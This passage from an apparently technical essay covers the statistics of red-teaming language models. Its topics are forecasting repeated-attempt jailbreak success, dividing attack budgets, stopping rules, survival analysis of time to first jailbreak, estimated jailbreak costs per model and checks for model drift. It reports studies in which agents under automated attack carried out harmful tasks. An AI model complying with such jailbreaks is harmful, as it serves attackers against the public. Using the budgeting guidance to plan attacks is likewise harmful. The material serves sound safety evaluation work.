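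A simpler method takes each instruction's raw success rate, $k/n$, and calculates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. This method wrongly predicts that instructions with no successes so far will never break, while it treats an instruction with a single success in 100 attempts as practically certain to break within 1,000. It therefore predicts that 74% of instructions will break, which is the share that has already broken, when the true figure is 89%.

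Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 HarmBench instructions with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per instruction to establish the true rates, then drew 100 at random to stand in for the red team's results. The beta-binomial predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. Their largest average error for any combination was about 6 points, and the predictions were more often too low than too high.

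It also worked from much smaller samples when the target number of attempts was closer. In one combination, it used ten attempts per instruction to predict that 93.1% of instructions would break within fifty. The true figure was 93.3%, and the simple method predicted 70.6%.

The fitted $\alpha$ also explains why attack methods can change rank as the budget grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, method A succeeded more often than method B on the first attempt, but B had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Within 1,000 attempts, B ($\alpha=0.37$) had broken 93% of instructions and A ($\alpha=0.16$) had broken 75%. With ten times as many attempts, 43% of the instructions B had not yet broken would remain unbroken, compared with 69% for A. A red team that compared the methods on single attempts would have chosen A, which was worse at any large budget.

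#### When the curve may not hold

A Beta distribution is convenient, but success rates may not follow one. It fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, by the tests Feng and colleagues used. The other three tended to have too many instructions with success rates near zero or one.

An excess of instructions with success rates near zero matters most for extrapolation. Under a Beta distribution, every instruction breaks eventually. If 20% of instructions can never break, the true share of broken instructions levels off at 80%, but 100 attempts may not be enough to distinguish unbreakable instructions from ones that break once in a thousand attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable instructions, although their main results don't use it.

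Newer work gives some reason for caution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success under repeated attempts does not follow a clean power law. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with an added defence and found that between 33% and 85% of instructions were still unbroken after 100 attempts each. Results like these can't show how many of the remaining instructions would eventually break.

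The prediction also inherits the judge's errors, so it can extrapolate recorded successes accurately and still be a poor forecast of real ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, one attack method in the study by Feng and colleagues broke 98% of instructions within 1,000 attempts according to one judge and 88% according to the other. The gap can be much wider with a crude judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which repeating unchanged requests had a recorded success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded the answers.

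All these tests used models that are well behind today's best. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with between 72% and 100% of instructions within 1,000 attempts. They left out costlier frontier models because of their budget. Zhang and colleagues also used older open models. It is therefore unclear how well the method would work on a target model that almost never complies. If 15,900 attempts produced three successes, the estimate of $\alpha$ would depend almost entirely on those three.

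### Dividing a fixed number of attempts

If the test set is large, a team has to choose between testing more instructions and making more attempts on each. Feng and colleagues compared several ways to divide the same total budget.

| Total attempts | Instructions | Attempts on each | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 800 | 40 | 20 | 3.46 |
| About 800 | 80 | 10 | 2.98 |
| About 800 | 159 | 5 | 3.42 |
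| About 8,000 | 40 | 200 | 2.27 |
| About 8,000 | 80 | 100 | 2.19 |
| About 8,000 | 159 | 50 | 2.15 |

(The paper labels these totals as 8,000 and 80,000, but the numbers of instructions and attempts it lists multiply to a tenth of that.)

With the smaller budget, ten attempts on each of 80 instructions did best. Five attempts are often too few to show whether attempts on an instruction succeed occasionally or hardly ever, while a second ten attempts on the same instruction add less information than ten on a new one. With the larger budget, using all 159 instructions did best. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts and no limit on the number of instructions, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most stable with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 instructions. The differences in the table are modest, especially with the larger budget, so ten is only a rough guide.

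Feng and colleagues also tried uneven budgets, giving each instruction a random number of attempts between one and twice the average. This consistently raised the error compared with an even division. Such a result is expected when attempts on the same instruction have diminishing returns, because taking attempts away from one instruction raises the error more than adding them to another lowers it.

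#### Letting the counts decide

Randomly uneven allocation doesn't show what happens when the results determine which problems get more attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested a results-based rule for the same kind of forecast. It always gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts.

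Until every instruction has broken, this rule rotates through the unbroken ones. Although designed for forecasting, it therefore gives the same order as the best rule for breaking instructions when the team has no prior information. On a well-defended target model, where some instructions never break, the two rules would always give the same order.

Kazdan and colleagues explain why forecasting favours hard instructions. Suppose the goal is to estimate the chance that an instruction survives $k$ attempts, $(1-p)^k$. A small error in $p$ changes this by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much, while the standard error of $p$ after $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Multiplying the two and minimising the total variance gives

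$$n_i\propto\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)^{2k-1}}.$$

With $k=1$ this is Neyman allocation, which gives the most attempts to instructions with a success rate of one half. For larger $k$, the peak moves to a success rate of $1/(2k)$. A team that wants to know which instructions a attacker could break within twenty attempts should therefore concentrate on those with success rates around 2.5%, and would need almost no attempts on those that succeed half the time.

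The formula requires success rates that the team doesn't know, and it favours instructions whose rates are especially hard to estimate. If $p=1/(2k)$, $k$ attempts produce only half a success on average. The count-based rule is a workable substitute because it only requires identifying the easy instructions and giving them no further attempts.

On recorded attempts from AdvBench and from mathematics and coding problems, Kazdan and colleagues predicted success rates at large budgets better than earlier methods. But they had also improved the statistical fit, and they could not isolate how much of the gain came from adaptive allocation. Adaptive allocation made a clear difference in some simulations. In one, half the problems had a success rate of 0.3 and the other half were impossible. Dividing the attempts equally left too few on the impossible problems to distinguish them from merely hard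 ones, so the forecast was too high.

When most problems were hard, allocating attempts by the counts did little or no better than allocating them evenly. Few problems dropped out, so the two methods divided the attempts in almost the same way. A red team facing a strong target model is likely to be in the same position.

#### Where feedback does help

Running results are more useful when one success is evidence about the next attempt. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that attack systems that favour what has already worked had more successes than random choice. Choosing among attack methods is similar, since a method that works on one instruction may work on others. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which used newer models including GPT-5.2, found that past success rates were a strong guide to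 which attack methods to try first, and that running feedback helped most when those rates were out of date.

None of this contradicts the result that favours rotation, because an attack method, unlike a broken instruction, is still worth using after it succeeds.

### What the team learns first

As in the earlier simulation, the experiments on real models showed that a team can estimate a test set's distribution of difficulty long before it can estimate the difficulty of particular instructions. Feng and colleagues still got a reasonable forecast of the whole set when they fitted their model to only 40 of the 159 instructions. The average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, still far below that of the simple method.

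Individual rates take longer to estimate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a prompt produces a failure settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples. Hard instructions may need more, because an estimate can be stable but wrong. If the success rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the first fifty attempts succeeds, in which case the estimate stays at zero throughout.

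A team can use the distribution to plan its total budget. Feng and colleagues reversed their formula to estimate how many attempts per instruction would break 95% of the set. From 200 attempts each, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Such predictions are more sensitive to error when $\alpha$ is small, because the formula raises the ratio of unbroken shares to the power $1/\alpha$. In the example with 26% unbroken after 100 attempts, reaching 95% would take about 6,400 attempts per instruction if $\alpha=0.4$, but about 11,600 if $\alpha=0.35$.

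The distribution is much less useful for deciding where the next attempt should go. Suppose the team in that example has 159 instructions and makes up to 100 attempts on each, which leaves about 42 unbroken. With $\alpha=0.4$, it can expect about 25 of those to break if it continues to 1,000 attempts each. But all 42 have failed 100 times, so the model gives each the same 60% chance of breaking by then. Rotating through them would take roughly 21,000 more attempts, or about 840 for each instruction that breaks.

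## When to stop attempting an instruction

An adaptive exam usually stops when the standard error of its ability estimate is small enough. A red team trying to break instructions stops working on one when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. This rule affects what the team can conclude about both the instructions that broke and those that didn't.

### What a run of failures rules out

The 95% upper limit on an instruction's success rate after $n$ straight failures is about $3/n$. The exact formula gives 26% after ten failures, 14% after twenty and 3% after a hundred.

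The upper limit after $n$ straight failures is the success rate at which $n$ attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. At that rate, another $n$ attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so a hundred failures can't rule out a 95% chance that the next hundred attempts would break the instruction. To be 95% confident that an attacker with twenty attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the team would need about 1,170 straight failures.

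*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ordinary confidence interval may fail if the evaluator decides when to stop by looking at the results. The upper limit for an unbroken instruction avoids this problem. For a given success rate $p$, let $m$ be the number of failures at which the limit first falls below $p$. The limit can be wrong only if the first $m$ attempts all fail, which happens less than 5% of the time, however long the team continues.

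But the 95% confidence applies to an instruction chosen before testing, and the unbroken instructions have been selected by their results. If 100 instructions all have a success rate of 0.3, about three will remain unbroken after ten attempts, and the 26% limit will be wrong for all of them. A prior can correct for this selection. With the Beta prior used earlier ($\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$), there is a 95% chance that an instruction's rate is below 11% after ten failures, or below 1.6% after a hundred. These limits apply to the unbroken instructions, but only if the prior is right.

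A rule that stops when an estimate is precise enough, as an adaptive exam does, can stop too early on hard instructions. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes such a rule from the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten planned trials per item, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the rule requires an interval five times as narrow.

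Extra caution before stopping makes sense. After 59 straight failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on an instruction's success rate is just under 5%, but an instruction with a true rate of 1% would fail 59 times in a row 55% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 straight failures, which the same instruction would produce only 5% of the time.

### When another attempt is not worth its cost

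A team with a fixed budget has no reason to leave attempts unused. If it can spend the money on something else, it should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt falls below its cost.

With the same Beta prior, the expected success rate after $k$ failures is $0.4/(4.4+k)$. If a success is worth the cost of 100 attempts, the team should stop after 36 failures, when the expected rate drops below 1%. If it is worth the cost of 1,000 attempts, the team should stop after 396. Looking further ahead would not change the decision, because another failure can only lower the expected rate. Instructions with the same prior and value should therefore have the same cap, and more serious instructions should have a higher one.

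A team that only needs to distinguish two success rates, such as 1% and 10%, can instead use Wald's sequential test to decide when to stop. Each failure lowers the test's running total by $\ln(0.99/0.90)=0.095$, so it reaches the lower boundary of −2.94 after 31 straight failures. If the true success rate were 10%, 31 straight failures would occur only 4% of the time. The team can then conclude that the rate is closer to 1% than to 10%, though even 1% may be too high for a dangerous request.

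### Why stopping at the first success inflates the rate

When the team stops at the first success, on attempt $T$, the raw success rate is $1/T$. If the true rate is one half, the raw rate is 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, 1/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its average is

$$1\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\cdots=\ln2\approx0.69.$$

The bias is proportionally larger for harder instructions. At a true rate of 0.1, the average raw rate is 0.26, or 0.25 if the team gives up after twenty failures and records zero. An early success produces a very high raw rate, and the team stops before further attempts would lower it.

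The correction is to subtract one from both counts. If the team stops at the $r$-th success, on attempt $n$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{r-1}{n-1}.$$

*Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) gives this formula and notes that the raw rate, $r/n$, may be considerably biased when $r$ is small. With $r=5$ and a true rate of 0.1, the raw rate averages 0.12.

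For $r=1$, the corrected estimate is one if the first attempt succeeds and zero otherwise, which makes it useless for a single instruction. Averaged over a test set, it gives the share of instructions broken on the first attempt. This is an unbiased estimate of the average success rate, but it ignores every later attempt.

Dividing all successes by all attempts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose half the instructions have a success rate of 50% and half have a rate of 1%, with a cap of 20 attempts per instruction. The easy ones use about two attempts each on average and the hard ones about 18, so the pooled rate is about 6%, while the true average is 25.5%.

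A team that needs an accurate success rate for one instruction should continue past the first success and stop at a preset number of successes. About eleven is sensible, since a reasonably precise difficulty estimate needs roughly that many. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described this method in 1945, according to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that it is useful for rare events.

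Bayesian estimates don't need this correction. As Pilditch explains, the posterior depends on the prior and the observed results, not on the stopping rule. Two failures followed by a success give an estimate of $1.4/7.4=0.19$ under the Beta prior, whether the team planned three attempts or stopped because the third succeeded.

### Measuring the time to the first success

An instruction that remains unbroken after $n$ attempts is a *censored observation*. The team knows that the first success would take more than $n$ attempts, but not how many more. Calling the instruction safe would treat that number as infinite, while leaving the instruction out of the average number of attempts would make the target model look easier to break than it is.

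*Survival analysis* handles such data. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If $T$ is the attempt on which an instruction first breaks, the *discovery curve* $D(s)$ is the probability that $T\le s$, and the survival curve is $1-D(s)$. The *hazard* is the chance that attempt $s$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed.

The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* calculates the curve from these hazards. If $n_k$ instructions receive a $k$-th attempt and $d_k$ of them break on it, then

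$$\hat D(s)=1-\prod_{k\le s}\left(1-\frac{d_k}{n_k}\right).$$

When every instruction has the same cap, the discovery curve equals the share broken so far. The curve is most useful when the caps differ. Suppose 40 of 100 instructions break within ten attempts. The team then drops 30 of the other 60 and makes ten more attempts on each of the rest, which breaks ten more. The plain share broken is 50%, but the estimated survival is $0.60\times20/30=0.40$, so the discovery curve reaches 60% at twenty attempts. This estimate is right only if the team dropped instructions for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. If it dropped those that seemed hardest, 60% is too high.

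The hazard can fall without the target model becoming more resistant, because the easy instructions tend to break first and leave the hard ones. In the earlier mixture of instructions with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, the hazard falls from 25.5% on the first attempt to 1.1% on the tenth, although no instruction's success rate changes.

Two discovery curves can reach the same height at different speeds. The *restricted mean* summarises speed within a budget of $B$ attempts by averaging the smaller of $B$ and $T$, the number of attempts needed to break an instruction. With $B = 10$, the restricted mean is 4.6 attempts if 60% of instructions break on the first attempt and the rest don't break within ten, but 10 if the same 60% break on the tenth.

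#### A study of agents in seven languages

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. The test set had 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 instructions. An automated attacker tried up to ten plans per instruction, each in a conversation of up to ten turns. It stopped at the first plan that completed the task. If all ten failed, the instruction counted as censored.

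The table gives the English results. The score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target model | Broken within ten plans | Score, one request | Score, up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 16.0 | 32.3 |

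The last column uses the best score from all the plans tried on an instruction, so some of the increase may come from having more chances. Cutting the limit from ten plans to five lowered the scores by only about 9%, which suggests that most of the harmful behaviour appeared within the first five plans.

Talokar and colleagues summarise speed with Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, the sum of the discovery curve's heights from the first plan to the last. A higher value means earlier success. Qwen3-Next was the easiest model to break by this measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest.

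They also tested whether the language of the conversation affects the hazard, using a Cox model:

$$h_i(s\mid x)=h_i^0(s)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

Here $h_i^0(s)$ is the hazard for harmful task $i$ in English, $x$ is 1 for the other language and 0 for English, and $e^\beta$ is the *hazard ratio*. Each task has its own baseline, so the comparison between languages does not mix easy tasks with hard ones. A ratio of 2 means an unbroken instruction in the other language is twice as likely to break on the next plan as it would be in English.

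Of 18 comparisons (six languages on three target models), five had 95% intervals that excluded a ratio of 1.

| Target model | Language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 |

Chance alone would produce about one such interval in 18, so some of these differences are probably real. But they run in opposite directions on the two models, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. The low ratios for Qwen3-Next also seem to come more from clumsy use of foreign-language tools, which left harmful tasks unfinished, than from better refusals.

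A discrete-time model can replace the Cox model when attempts come in numbered steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each of twenty steps to study when agents choose to end an episode. A red team could use the same regression to compare languages, judges or model versions without assuming that the hazard stays constant across attempts.

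#### What continuing after a success adds

If a team makes a fixed number of trials on every instruction, even after successes, it can estimate the whole discovery curve from the counts. With $H$ successes in $G$ trials, the estimated chance that $N$ attempts all fail is

$$\binom{G-H}{N}\bigg/\binom{G}{N},$$

the share of all possible sets of $N$ trials that contain no success. Two successes in 100 trials give an 81% chance of surviving ten attempts.

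*Escaping Alignment* uses this formula with 10,000 trials per prompt. At large budgets, the average survival curve depended on the hardest prompt. The far end of a discovery curve may therefore reflect one unusual instruction, especially in a small test set.

### Equal calls or equal dollars

Discovery curves for different attack methods are comparable only if an attempt uses about the same amount of resources in each. One solution is to count calls to the target model, as He and colleagues do in Fair ASR. Every response counts, including refusals, blocked responses and responses from practice runs. Each response in a batch counts separately.

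The average number of target calls is a restricted mean, because an instruction still unbroken after 100 calls is counted as 100. In the earlier comparison, the ranking of two methods reversed between five and 100 calls. The method that had broken fewer instructions after 100 calls still used fewer calls on average, 16.2 against 27.4, so a team with a small budget might reasonably prefer it.

He and colleagues compared 11 attack methods on five target models. Seven of the methods use a second language model to write their attempts. On average, a simpler method without one broke 81.3% of the instructions within 100 calls, a higher share than six of those seven methods broke. Some methods had only a short fixed list of prompts, so a larger budget could not help them. If no prompt on the list breaks an instruction, the result is not censored in the usual sense, because the method has no attempts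 left.

Counting only calls to the target model leaves out the attacker's own computation. In a separate test that allowed at most 20 target calls per instruction, one method broke 31% of instructions on GPT-5 and needed 26 calls to the attacker's own model for each. Another broke 85% with about seven. He et al. also note that call counts leave out token prices and the human work of developing a method, and that Fair ASR doesn't yet cover multi-turn conversations.

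The *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to find a *reliable* jailbreak, meaning one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one by random search, from tests in June and July 2026.

| Target model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
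|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The cells marked ">" are censored. If none of 1,000 random candidates is reliable, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that are reliable, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. All 12 censored cells have this same lower bound of 333, even though the models' prices differ, so it can't be used to rank the cells.

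The floor also applies only to random search. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 combinations chosen by an expert were reliable jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 231 and 18. The tests didn't include methods that adapt to the target model's responses, and those methods might succeed where random search fails.

The cost estimates assume the attacker gives up quickly on weak candidates. Each candidate gets eight trials, and only those with at least four successes go on to a test of about 100 trials. A candidate with a 20% success rate passes this screen 6% of the time, and one with an 80% rate passes 99% of the time. Without the screen, the estimate for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. A screen of three or five trials would have been somewhat cheaper.

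The judge's errors may have kept some reliable jailbreaks from being counted. On 600 responses labelled by people, it counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes, and in biology it missed 33%. If misses were random, a jailbreak that always worked in biology would have a recorded success rate of 67% on average, below the 75% needed. Some biology jailbreaks did reach 75% on the older Grok 4.3, so the misses probably aren't random, but the two ">" entries for biology are still weaker evidence of safety than they look.

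### When attempts are not independent

The upper limit of $3/n$ assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Near-identical attempts break the first assumption, even if their results are only partly alike. If the results of attempts on one instruction have a correlation of $\rho$ beyond what its success rate explains, $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

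independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, 100 attempts are worth about nine, and 100 failures leave an upper limit of about 28% instead of 3%.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* makes a similar adjustment for jailbreaks that share components. Ten equally successful candidates with a 50% overlap between every pair count as fewer than two distinct ones, which multiplies the estimated cost by 5.5.

Methods that use earlier responses violate both assumptions. If a method improves as it goes, ten failures are weak evidence about the eleventh attempt. If it gets stuck on an unproductive approach, the failures may reflect that approach more than the instruction. The team can treat one complete run of the method as a single attempt and start the next run with no memory of the last. Talokar and colleagues do something similar by counting plans instead of conversation turns, although they deliberately make each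 plan different from the earlier ones.

Repeated harmful requests can also lead to rate limits, warnings or suspension, as He and colleagues point out. If the developer blocks an account after the twelfth of 40 attempts, the last 28 failures are not evidence of how the model would respond. The upper limit on the success rate against the model should then be based on 12 failures, which gives 22%, rather than on 40, which gives 7%. If the team is testing the whole service, however, the block is a successful defence and belongs in the results. The team should decide before it starts whether it is testing the model or the service.

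Hosted models can also change during a test. He and colleagues tested fixed, dated versions of the OpenAI models, but used Claude and Gemini as the providers served them at the time. If a developer tightened a filter halfway through, every later instruction would look harder. Rotation limits the damage because each pass gives every unbroken instruction one attempt under roughly the same conditions. A team that finishes one instruction before starting the next can easily mistake a change in the model for a difference in difficulty.

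#### Checking for drift with reference instructions

Even with rotation, the success rate normally falls from pass to pass because the easy instructions succeed first and the harder ones remain. To distinguish this decline from a change in the target model, the team can keep attempting a few *reference instructions* throughout the test, even after they succeed. These serve the same purpose as the established items that anchor an exam's scale. The comparison works only if the attack method stays the same and does not learn from earlier attempts.

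Reference instructions should have success rates near one half. Suppose the team picks ten and makes ten attempts on each at the start and again halfway through. If their overall success rate falls from 50% to 30%, the difference is about three standard errors, which is strong evidence of a change. If their success rates were 1%, the first 100 attempts would produce one success on average, and a later result of zero would be little evidence of a change. The two checks take 200 attempts, a tenth of a 2,000-attempt budget.

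A fall in the reference rate could come from the judge, the account, or the target model and its filters. The team can rerun the judge on stored responses to see whether its decisions have changed, and repeat the reference attempts from another account that the developer has approved for testing. If the judge is stable and both accounts give the same lower rate, the target model or its filters have probably changed. In that case, only failures from after the change count towards the upper limit for the current version. For an instruction with 60 failures before the change and ten after, that limit is 26%, whereas counting all 70 would give 4%.
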